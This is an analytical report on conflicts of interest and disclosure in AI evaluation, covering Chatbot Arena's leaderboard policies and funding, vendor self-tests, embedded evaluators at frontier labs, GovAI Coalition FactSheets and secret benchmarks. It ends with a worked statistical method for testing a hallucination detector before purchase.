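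Arena also rejected the claim that training on its data could improve performance by 112%. In the experiment behind the claim, a model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the share of Arena data in its training rose from zero to 70%. The test was ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions on which a model, instead of human voters, judges the answers. Singh and colleagues noted that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general, and a model trained on Arena's questions may gain more on ArenaHard than it would with real voters. The experiment shows that the data are valuable, but the gain on the live leaderboard remains unknown.

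Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer them. This explains part of the imbalance in how often models appear, but the leading developers still receive more data.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts one of them fully.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
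|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers can test several, subject to the system's capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted. |
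| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, "with adjustments", and Arena reweights the votes when it calculates scores. |
| List every retired model | Adopted. |

Since 18 September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The label stays until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had proposed to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every developer but does not specify how many votes are enough.

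New votes correct for luck because they played no part in the choice of variant. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and an 11-point excess, 3,000 more votes would halve the excess and 30,000 more would reduce it to one point. Arena could remove the excess immediately by discarding the votes from before the release.

Arena also closed most of the loophole that Meta had used. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, make that model public within two weeks, and keep it available for at least 30 days. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test or suppress the score.

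The promise to share data has become weaker. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* said that from July 2025 the company would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it. Under the current policy, Arena promises only "portions" of the data. The policy also states that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what Arena releases. With only some of the votes, however, outsiders can check the method but cannot recalculate every score.

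### Who owns Arena and who pays it

When Singh and colleagues wrote, Arena was still mostly an academic project, and its early money came from grants and donations. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google. Google, which had models on the leaderboard, was therefore already helping to fund it through Kaggle.

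LMArena raised $150 million in January 2026 from a group led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office. Its annualised revenue was then $30 million, and it more than tripled by June. In October, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a further investment of $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, so both firms own stakes in companies whose models Arena ranks.

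Arena's revenue also comes from the laboratories. Felicis, which has an interest in presenting the business as successful, says that the world's leading model developers use Arena's paid evaluations. When it launched the service, LMArena promised to treat all models alike and to apply the same method to every publicly released model "regardless of any commercial interest". It also offered flexible prices to non-profit institutions and makers of open models.

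Payment could affect the ranking even if Arena kept that promise. A developer that acts on the paid analysis of its model will probably win more votes next time. Customers' scores would then rise relative to those of developers who do not pay, even though the votes were genuine and Arena favoured no one.

A change to one of Arena's newer leaderboards shows how hard it is to tell favouritism from good judgement. Agent Arena ranks AI agents, and one of its measures, steerability, used to count only how well a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. On 30 September 2026 Arena began to count every turn of the conversation it could judge, explaining that the newest frontier models had an advantage that the old score did not capture. The new rule is clearly better than the old one, but it also helps the most advanced developers, who are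 the most likely customers. Arena published its reasons and said it would release the recalculated scores. That is about as much as one could ask, but outsiders still cannot tell whether its staff checked which models would gain before they settled on the rule.

If Arena published a dated list of its customers along with the votes, outsiders could look for favouritism by comparing how each developer's models performed against the same opponents before and after that developer began to pay. A rise in performance would not prove favouritism, because better analysis could also cause it. If there were no rise, a buyer would have much less to worry about.

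### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes open-source software that developers use to compare models and prompts and to find weaknesses in their own applications by attacking them. OpenAI said the software would stay open source. Promptfoo's users include companies choosing between OpenAI's models and its rivals', so OpenAI benefits if the comparisons favor its models.

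The promise protects users more here than it would for most software. Anyone can read the code that calculates a score, so OpenAI could not add points for its own models without leaving evidence. The licence also lets other people copy the program and develop it separately if they dislike what OpenAI does with it, and OpenAI cannot later withdraw existing copies.

Open code protects users less well against slower changes. OpenAI decides which features its engineers build and how quickly the tool supports a competitor's new model. It can also choose the default judge. If that judge is an OpenAI model and scores answers from its own model family higher, comparisons will favour OpenAI even though the code is neutral. Users can select another judge, but many never change the default. A promise about the open program does not cover any paid service that runs on OpenAI's servers.

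Users can check for at least some of this because versions from before the purchase are still available. A company can run an old version and a new one on the same few hundred answers, first with the default settings and then with a judge from a different developer. If the verdicts differ between versions only under the default settings, the cause is the choice of judge or its instructions. Closed products such as hosted detectors are harder to test because the old version usually disappears on the day of the update.

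Most other recent buyers in this market, such as Dynatrace and Cisco, are not known for selling frontier models, so they have less reason to favour one developer over another. Like any vendor, they still have reason to make their own products look good.

### Vendors that win their own comparisons

Some vendors publish comparisons of competing tools and recommend their own. As described earlier, Blue Guardrails and Guardrails AI each came first in a test it ran itself. Ignoring both results for that reason would go too far, and a small calculation with invented figures shows by how much.

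Suppose seven detectors compete in a test, and one that really is the best would win 70% of the time. If all seven are equally good, each has a one in seven chance of winning. A win is therefore 4.9 times as likely for a detector that is the best as for one of seven equals, so a single test is fairly good evidence if the tester will publish the result whatever it is.

Now suppose the vendor tries five datasets and publishes only if it wins at least once. If the detectors are equal, the chance of at least one win is 1 − (6/7)⁵, or 54%. If the vendor's product is the best, the chance is 99.8%. A published win is therefore only 1.9 times as likely if the product is the best as it is if the detectors are equal. It is still evidence for the product, but much weaker than if the vendor had committed to one test.

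Choosing among five datasets could easily produce a lead of two or three points on a few hundred answers by luck, but luck alone would not produce the 32-point lead that Blue Guardrails reported. That lead must have another cause, and knowing that the vendor has a financial interest does not help identify it.

### Evaluators inside the frontier laboratories

The developers of the most advanced models also hire third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI systems they did not build, or give them access. Since September 2026, some of these evaluators have begun working inside the companies. The first to do so at Anthropic was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's announcement said that it pays Faculty and that such work should not be funded this way.

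Control over publication can matter as much as payment. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 13 October. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators that they could publish their main findings freely. But two people who knew about the negotiations said that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could make public. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach rivals.

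Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports but usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published terms for independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

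A company with a right to redact can still remove a great deal. In METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its conclusion and disclose the cuts, so readers know that they haven't seen most of the strongest evidence. They are much better off than if they didn't know anything was missing.

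*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader criticism, aimed at the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. The Forum had published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work, which said that AI companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's own members are not. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. These charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

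One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work on AI risk. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who also advised Transluce. Bak-Coleman's test, taken from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He suggests imagining the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI companies.

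The links Bak-Coleman describes are a matter of public record, though he concedes that his map of them is incomplete. It is less clear how they would affect the evaluators' findings. A donor who owns shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, while one who gives money because AI seems dangerous might prefer an alarming one, and many of these donors seem to fit both descriptions. The same money could therefore push findings in either direction, whereas everyone knew which answer tobacco and oil funders wanted. Bak-Coleman does not point to a report that the money distorted.

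METR also said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is some evidence against the idea that evaluators are lenient with companies that give them access. But it gives no reason to dismiss the opposite worry, that evaluators overstate progress to please donors, because a donor who fears fast progress would welcome the finding.

Bak-Coleman expects the reply that particular people have sold or given away their shares. He answers that his concern is structure and whether the public will see the evaluators as legitimate. He has a good case on legitimacy, because the public cannot inspect anyone's motives. But a report's methods and data are better evidence of whether it is right than its author's employment history.

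### From an interest to a bias

The argument over Chatbot Arena shows that dismissing evidence because its source has something to gain can mean discarding sound results. Cohere stood to benefit if people trusted the leaderboard less, and Arena if they trusted it more. Yet Cohere's count of Meta's variants went unchallenged, and Arena's 11-point estimate agrees with a simple independent calculation.

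The paper's weakest claim, a gain of about 100 points, depended on the spread between variants, which the researchers could choose freely. That does not show that they chose it to hurt Arena, since researchers with no stake in the result also make poor assumptions. It does suggest that when an author has an interest in the result, a reader should first check the choices that the data did not settle, such as the test set, the threshold, the definition of an error and the decision to stop testing.

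A conflict of interest therefore shows that someone had a reason to make those choices in a particular direction, but not that they did so or how much difference it made. An evaluator without a conflict can also be wrong. The students who built Workado's detector and gave it away reported its weak results more faithfully than the company that sold it.

Some arrangements reduce the risk by changing who makes the choices:

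- **Preregistered reporting.** The tester publishes the tools, data, thresholds and measures before the test, and promises to report every result. This is the most direct cure for best-of-ten selection. Magesh and colleagues did part of it when they registered their questions about legal research tools in advance. If a vendor has already run many tests, it can at least disclose the number, so that readers can estimate the inflation.
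- **Publication rights.** The contract allows the evaluator to publish without the company's approval, limits redactions to named categories and requires the report to show where they are. The evaluator should agree this before it starts, since a company that has seen bad results has more reason to be strict.
- **Pooled funding.** Several vendors or buyers pay into a common fund, and someone other than the company under test chooses the evaluator. An evaluator that reports bad news then doesn't lose its only client, although contributors who dislike the results can still leave the pool.

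None of these safeguards protects against every problem. A preregistered test can use bad labels, and an evaluator with full publication rights may still want to be invited back. Pooled funding is probably the least useful if all the money comes from vendors, because they share an interest in a test that most of them pass.

### What an independent test costs

Independent testing is expensive mainly because people have to produce the reference labels. Suppose an outside laboratory compares several hallucination detectors on 500 answers. Two experts each spend five minutes checking every answer against its source, which takes about 83 hours in total. If they disagree on 15% of the answers, a third expert needs about six more hours to check those. At $120 an hour, the labels cost about $10,700. Once the labels exist, testing another detector costs little more than the fee for 500 requests.

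A single small company might reasonably refuse to spend that much to choose a detector. Fifty companies with similar chatbots would pay about $214 each if they split the cost, though the saving depends on how similar their chatbots are. The laboratory also has to collect new answers from time to time, or vendors will start to tune their detectors to the old ones.

Arena avoids most of this expense because visitors judge models for free, but testing still takes up their time. Singh and colleagues submitted only two copies of their small model for this reason. At Arena's present minimum of 1,000 votes per model, testing 27 private variants takes at least 27,000 votes, most of them on models the public will never be able to use.

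## What vendors disclose when asked, and their reasons for secrecy

Asking a vendor how well its product works is much cheaper than paying for an independent test. The best evidence of how vendors respond comes from local government in the United States. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, city staff asked companies for details about privacy and data use and found them hesitant to answer. Other public agencies had the same concerns, and in November 2023 about 50 of them held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition. It has more than 900 member agencies, according to *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026).

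The Coalition asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet, a form with 23 questions about an AI system. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. The vendors sold many kinds of AI products, such as chatbots for residents and software for reviewing building permits, so the study is not specifically about evaluation vendors.

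### What the 39 FactSheets contained

Several questions on the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* would suit an evaluation product well. The Coalition asks vendors what data they used for testing, what errors the system makes and when, whether customers can stay on the old model after an update, and whether an independent party has studied the system's accuracy. It also asks for the vendor's performance metrics, followed by "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" Vendors answer in open text boxes and decide how much to write.

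Two researchers scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, and applied it to intended use, governance, training data, and testing. For performance, the scale works like this:

| Score | What the vendor discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about testing, or reassurance without specifics | An office chatbot "demonstrates high accuracy based on internal validation tests" |
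| 2 | Some information, such as a result without a method | Another office chatbot has a "precision" of 79.5%, against a target of 90% |
| 3 | The method, the results, who ran the tests, and when the vendor repeats them | None of the 39 |

Vendors were best at describing what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a metric, such as accuracy, without giving a number. No vendor reported a test on public data, so outsiders could not repeat any of the tests. Some vendors answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70–90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports.

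Even the numbers that vendors did give are hard to use. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If it tested 20 answers, the true accuracy could be from about 70% to 97%. If it tested 2,000, the range is 89% to 91%. The vendor could have settled this by giving the sample size, without revealing to competitors how the product works. The vendor of the chatbot with 79.5% "precision" used the word for answers that are correct and address the question, which is closer to accuracy than to precision in the usual sense.

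The sample is small, and every vendor in it had chosen to deal with the Coalition. Companies that avoid such forms may disclose even less, though the vendors in the sample may have told their customers more in private. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, and the paper reports both 21 and 22 as the number of FactSheets with the lowest testing score.

*Opening the Book* (Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur, 2025), a larger CDT survey, found a similar pattern in a different market, AI products for schools. It reviewed what more than 100 companies had published about their products. The average transparency score was 4 out of 16, and the companies that tried to be open mostly described intended use. CDT designed the scales for both studies, so the scales share some assumptions about what counts as transparency.

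### Why vendors say so little

Part of the trouble is that people use the FactSheet for different purposes. The Coalition introduced it to help agencies judge quality, and most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported stricter evaluation. But the Coalition also publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, where officials may first come across a product. Vendors therefore treat the form as an advertisement, which gives them little reason to list the conditions in which their products fail. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors and officials also described the form as a way to begin a working relationship in which the vendor would reveal more over time.

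The vendors gave three main reasons for holding back:

- **Public records.** Citizens and companies can request documents that a vendor sends to a government agency. One vendor worried that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, told vendors that the Coalition might publish what they wrote.
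- **Competition.** Vendors regarded their instructions to models and their methods of adapting them as valuable assets. "That's our edge", said one.
- **Other companies' models.** Many vendors build on a model such as GPT-4 and do not know what data its developer trained it on, so they cannot tell a customer.

The vendor who worried about public records ran a one-person company selling an AI governance platform, so it was the closest of the nine to an evaluation vendor. They also said that in state and local government, sharing more had led to better opportunities.

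The study's percentages do not apply to evaluation vendors, but some of the reasons for secrecy do. A detector vendor that rents its judge model cannot describe that model's training data either, and its instructions to the judge may be its most valuable asset. A supplier's contract can also limit what a vendor reveals. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) compares eleven AI systems on office tasks but withholds the name of one company that hosts models, because that company's terms prohibit benchmarking. Public records are less of a concern for evaluation vendors, since a private customer can sign a confidentiality agreement. These vendors also have less excuse for giving no results, because measuring AI systems is their business.

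None of the three reasons really explains a missing error rate, because a rival cannot copy a detector from its sensitivity and specificity. The vendor may never have measured them, or may have disliked the results. It may also prefer vague praise, which, unlike a specific figure, it has no legal duty to support with evidence. A buyer cannot tell which explanation is right from the omission alone.

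In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why vendors that can prove their quality should not stay silent about it. The best vendor will publish its error rates. Buyers will then think less of the others, so the second-best will publish too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. The argument assumes that every vendor knows its own quality and that buyers treat silence as bad news, and neither assumption is safe here. A vendor that has never tested its product has no error rates to publish, and if agencies buy from it anyway, it has little reason to start testing.

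### What buyers want to know

Some buyers do not want technical detail. A finance specialist in a small city told Kuehnert and colleagues that the programming did not matter and that the question was "how does it solve the problem?" This is a sensible way to buy permit software, because the city can see whether permits come out faster. But the buyer of a hallucination detector cannot see the hallucinations it misses, so an official who cares only about results should insist on error rates and can skip many of the questions about method.

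Other officials wanted to know more. One always thought about training data because of the risks to women and people of colour, and others asked whether a system would later train on their city's data. But many agencies lack the staff to interpret a detailed answer. They often rely on certificates such as SOC 2, which audits a company's security practices but does not establish whether an AI system's outputs are correct.

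Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works best as the start of a conversation. One official recalled that a vendor answered as well as it could because it knew the form "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Even a poor answer can prompt a useful question. If a vendor writes that results "totally depend on the use case", an agency can describe its own use case and ask for results on it. In TechBetter's *New research*, co-author Ravit Dotan advises agencies not to expect every detail at once, because doing so can overwhelm small vendors and put their intellectual property at risk.

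The advice suits a city negotiating a long contract but is less useful to a small company that buys a detector online and never speaks to the vendor. When a vendor answers privately, the next buyer has to ask the same questions again.

### Secret test questions

Evaluators have a strong reason to keep test questions secret, because developers collect training data from the internet and a published test can end up in it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the older programming-contest problems it was given but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. Outsiders usually cannot check for such contamination directly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026)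 reports that a 2025 transparency index found no major developer that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with tests.

Keeping a test secret doesn't completely remove the risk of contamination. According to a session description from the machine-learning conference ICLR, contamination becomes "impossible by design" if nobody ever releases the test. But an evaluator that tests a hosted model must send it the questions, and Truong and colleagues point out that the provider may log them, so a secret test still needs new questions from time to time.

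This argument justifies hiding the questions and the answer key, but not the number of questions, who labelled the answers, how often the judge errs, or who paid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, keeps the images in its face-recognition tests secret, often even after a test ends, but still publishes detailed results.

Stenstrom and colleagues work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and they keep their 128 test tasks secret. They do disclose that the tasks contain 987 separate checks, that Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models, and that all the authors have a conflict of interest. They also give confidence intervals, report that four of their seven groups of tasks no longer distinguish between the best systems, and record a hash of the test set so that any later change can be detected. These disclosures don't let a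 reader judge the quality of the questions, and the authors concede that a private test is "unfalsifiable by the reader".

When a vendor keeps its test questions and labels secret, readers at least need to know who its clients and annotators are. Bansal and Maini (2025) warn in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that companies running private tests may have business ties to the developers they test. They also argue that the preferences of a company's own expert annotators will favour models trained on that company's data. Readers who could see the questions and labels might notice such a bias.

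Even a secret test needs a public description of what it covers. In *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) accept that benchmark makers must withhold some questions, but want every evaluator to define what it is testing. Their example is a claim that a system has the fewest hallucinations in patient care, based on a test whose questions were nearly all about electronic medical records.

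Contamination is a smaller problem for a hallucination detector, because customers supply the answers it scores. Only the vendor's labelled validation set needs protection. A vendor with 1,000 examples could publish 50 to show buyers how it defines a hallucination, and keep the rest for measuring accuracy.

### Hidden scoring rules

A company that knows exactly how an evaluator scores its product can focus on raising the score instead of improving the product. Suppose a certifier gives 80% of its marks for avoiding invented facts and 20% for protecting customers' data. A developer with limited time may ignore data protection.

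Truong and colleagues review economic research on how secrecy can help. In a model by Ederer and colleagues (2018), the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights for two measures, such as 80/20 and 20/80, and says it will choose between them at random. A developer that dislikes risk will then work on both measures. This can produce better results than the best fully open rule if the developer knows more than the evaluator about which measure it finds easier to improve.

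The model justifies much less secrecy than a vendor might like. Everyone knows both sets of weights. The evaluator hides only which set it chose, and it could reveal that after the test. Other models that Truong and colleagues mention support openness, because developers who know the rule may respond with real improvements. Secret rules also tend to become known. A customer who can submit unlimited answers to a faithfulness tool will soon discover that padding them with copied facts raises the score.

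Gaming also requires someone who wants to fool the tool. Companies seeking a certificate or a high leaderboard rank often do. A shop that uses a detector to check its own chatbot has little to gain from a false score, although an outside contractor paid according to the score would benefit from one.

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to explain how they derive scores, but they also count the marking rule and the averaging method as test content, which they would keep private. Keeping both secret goes too far for a faithfulness score. The shoe shop's answer scored 0.83 under one method of combining the verdicts and 0 under another, so a customer who does not know the rule cannot interpret the score. Fear of gaming can justify hiding the exact wording of the judge's instructions or the weights in an upcoming test, but not how a tool combines its verdicts.

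### Dangerous test material

Some tests measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Publishing the questions, the model's best answers or the techniques for getting them could help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this but argue that outside experts should review the material in confidence. If even that is too risky, they argue, the developer should make a weaker claim. For example, it could say that it ran a restricted test but not use the result to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

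Vendors can justify withholding dangerous prompts, the responses and the detailed procedure because publishing them could help an attacker. Few commercial evaluation products contain such material, and a vendor that checks answers about shoe returns cannot give this reason. Even for a weapons test, disclosing the number of questions and the source of the funding would rarely help an attacker.

### Methods as a vendor's main asset

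A detector may consist of a rented judge model and two pages of instructions that took months of work and thousands of expensive labels to write. A competitor that obtained the instructions could offer the same product the next day without paying for the work or the labels. If vendors had to publish their instructions, they would have less reason to improve them, and buyers would eventually have worse detectors to choose from.

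Protecting a method from rivals is a good reason to keep the instructions, code and labelled examples secret, but a weaker reason to conceal the name of the judge model. A rival would learn something from the name, but customers need it to know which company receives their documents, and the vendor can tell them in confidence. A vendor with a better method can profit from it without revealing it by publishing error rates, because sensitivity and specificity measured on an independent sample will show how well the instructions work.

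### Self-disclosure without outside checks

Vendors in the GovAI Coalition's registry pledge to share information proactively, but the Coalition reviews their FactSheets mainly for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the Coalition not to base a quality certificate on the FactSheets alone. They recommend adding independent audits, trials and tests of the system, and having agencies tell each other how past purchases worked out.

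*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises a federal purchasing memo of December 2025 for letting vendors evaluate themselves. In March 2026, by contrast, California's governor ordered state agencies to create certification standards for AI vendors, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Certification will improve on self-disclosure only if someone tests the products, because a certifier that just reads vendors' answers will have the same problem as the Coalition.

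Written answers are useful even if nobody checks them immediately. A buyer can put them in the contract, a tester can try to reproduce the reported results, and a regulator can compare them with the company's records. More specific questions would probably help too. A vendor can answer an open question with a paragraph about its commitment to accuracy, but if the form has separate boxes for hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, the vendor has to enter four numbers or leave visible blanks.

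An honest answer can sometimes expose a problem without any test. If Workado had truthfully answered the FactSheet's question about test data, marketers would have known that its accuracy figure came from tests on academic text. But Workado could instead have repeated the claims on its website. CDT's scale measures how much a vendor discloses, not whether what it discloses is true, so the false answer could have scored at least as well as the honest one.

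## How to test a closed evaluation tool before buying it

If the vendor allows a trial, the buyer can compare the tool's verdicts with its own staff's judgement rather than take the vendor's written answers on trust. This requires no knowledge of the backend. For the shoe shop, a useful test takes two employees about 23 hours each, plus some time to settle disagreements.

### Fix the decision and draw the answers

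If the shop uses a hallucination detector to hold back suspicious answers until an employee has read them, it needs to know how many bad answers the tool catches and how many flags staff will have to read. If it only wants to track its chatbot's failure rate from month to month, mediocre sensitivity is enough, provided it stays the same. If it is choosing between two chatbots, the tool's error rates must be about equal for both, or the comparison will favour the chatbot whose mistakes the tool misses more often.

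Suppose the shop wants to hold back answers that the tool flags. Before the trial, it writes down that it will buy the tool if the tool catches at least half of the bad answers and flags no more than 100 of every 1,000 answers, the most its staff can read. Without a written rule, a manager who likes the software can relax the requirements after seeing the results. The shop should also set the pass threshold before the trial, or choose it on one batch of answers and test it on another.

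The shop then takes 1,000 answers at random from last month's logs, together with the passages the chatbot retrieved, and removes customers' personal details. Answers that the vendor supplies, or that customers complained about, would not represent ordinary use. The shop should not show the vendor its labels until the trial is over, because the vendor could adjust the tool to match them.

### Two people label without seeing the verdicts

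The labellers need a written definition of a bad answer. The shop might call an answer bad if it contains any statement that the retrieved passage does not support, even a true one, so the claim about post offices would make an answer bad. Two employees try the definition on about 30 practice answers, discuss the hard cases and then work separately.

Neither grader should see the tool's verdicts. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of written instructions for AI agents, a language model proposed labels for 500 passages, and the first author changed only 8.4% of them on review. The study does not count this as evidence that the labels are reliable, because a proposed label can influence the person reviewing it. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested AI "scanners" that read records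 of agents taking a benchmark and look for flaws in the benchmark. Their human graders could see the scanners' output during the final test, which may have made the scanners look better than they are. To avoid this, the buyer can shuffle flagged and unflagged answers together and remove the verdicts.

The two employees will disagree on some answers, and the shop should measure how often. Suppose they label 100 answers as follows:

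| | Second employee: bad | Second employee: good |
|---|---|---|
| First employee: bad | 6 | 4 |
| First employee: good | 4 | 86 |

They agree on 92 answers, which sounds excellent. But each called 90% of the answers good, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. The chance of both saying "good" would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of both saying "bad" would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two people cover:

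kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.56 reflects a real problem, since the two employees agreed on only six of the 14 answers that at least one of them called bad. The shop should read the eight disputed answers, tighten the definition and have both employees label again. A third person can settle any remaining disputes.

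Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers as well as on how often the labellers agree. If each employee had called half of the answers bad, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked its judges on a deliberately balanced sample, so it warns that its agreement figures do not describe the judges' average agreement on ordinary output.

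Vendors' agreement figures need similar care. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that judge models that matched people on about 85% of a well-known set of comparisons had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

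### Finding enough bad answers

Labeling 200 random answers and comparing the labels with the tool's results gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity when bad answers are rare. If 3% of answers are bad, the sample would include about six bad ones. If the tool flagged five of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The shop can do better by running the tool on all 1,000 answers first and using the verdicts to choose which to label. Suppose the tool flags 77. The employees label all 77, along with 200 chosen at random from the 923 it did not flag. They find 28 bad answers among the 77 and two among the 200.

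1. Precision is 28/77, or 36%.
2. The share of bad answers among the unflagged ones is about 2/200, or 1%.
3. The tool therefore missed about 1% of 923 answers, or 9.
4. Sensitivity is about 28 / (28 + 9), or 75%.

Each of the 200 unflagged answers stands for 4.6 answers in the full batch. If the shop forgot this, it would calculate sensitivity as 28/30, or 93%. It would also calculate the tool's accuracy as 226 of the 277 labelled answers, or 82%, when the correct estimate for the whole batch is 94%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does not report its judge's accuracy on such a sample, because the figure would mostly reflect how the sample was chosen.

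The 200 answers must also be drawn at random. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a buyer can use the tool's own scores to divide the answers into groups, and the estimate is valid as long as the buyer samples at random within each group and weights the groups by size. If an employee picked 200 short, easy answers instead, the other 723 could all be good or all be bad, so the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 4% to 93%.

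Even with a random draw, the estimate of 75% is shaky because it depends on just two bad answers. By a standard formula (the Wilson interval), 2 in 200 is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 3.6%. The tool may therefore have missed as few as three bad answers or as many as 33:

- 28 / (28 + 2.5) ≈ 92%
- 28 / (28 + 33) ≈ 46%

More labels narrow the range, though slowly. If 1% of the unflagged answers continue to turn out bad, the results would be roughly these:

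| Unflagged answers labelled | Bad answers found | Range for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 46% to 92% |
| 400 | 4 | 54% to 89% |
| 923 (all of them) | 9 | 62% to 86% |
| 2,000, from a batch of 5,000 | 20 | 66% to 82% |

Labelling all 923 would show how many bad answers the tool missed last month, but the shop wants to know how well the tool will do next month, and 37 bad answers is a small sample for predicting that. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed bad cases, which at a sensitivity of 75% gives a margin of 8.5 points either way. They sampled flagged and unflagged records separately, much as the shop does, and still had trouble finding that many. One scanner's sensitivity was estimated at 74%, with a range from 42% to 100%.

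The number of labels needed depends on the decision. The shop's rule requires the tool to catch at least half of the bad answers, and the range after 200 labels extends just below half. Labeling another 200 would take each employee about 17 hours and, if the results stayed about the same, would put the whole range above half. A shop that required 70% would still be unsure after 2,000 labels.

The first 277 labels are enough to test the vendor's claim of 95% sensitivity. If the claim were true, the tool would have missed only one or two of the roughly 30 bad answers in the batch. The chance that a random 200 of the 923 would include two of those misses is less than 5%.

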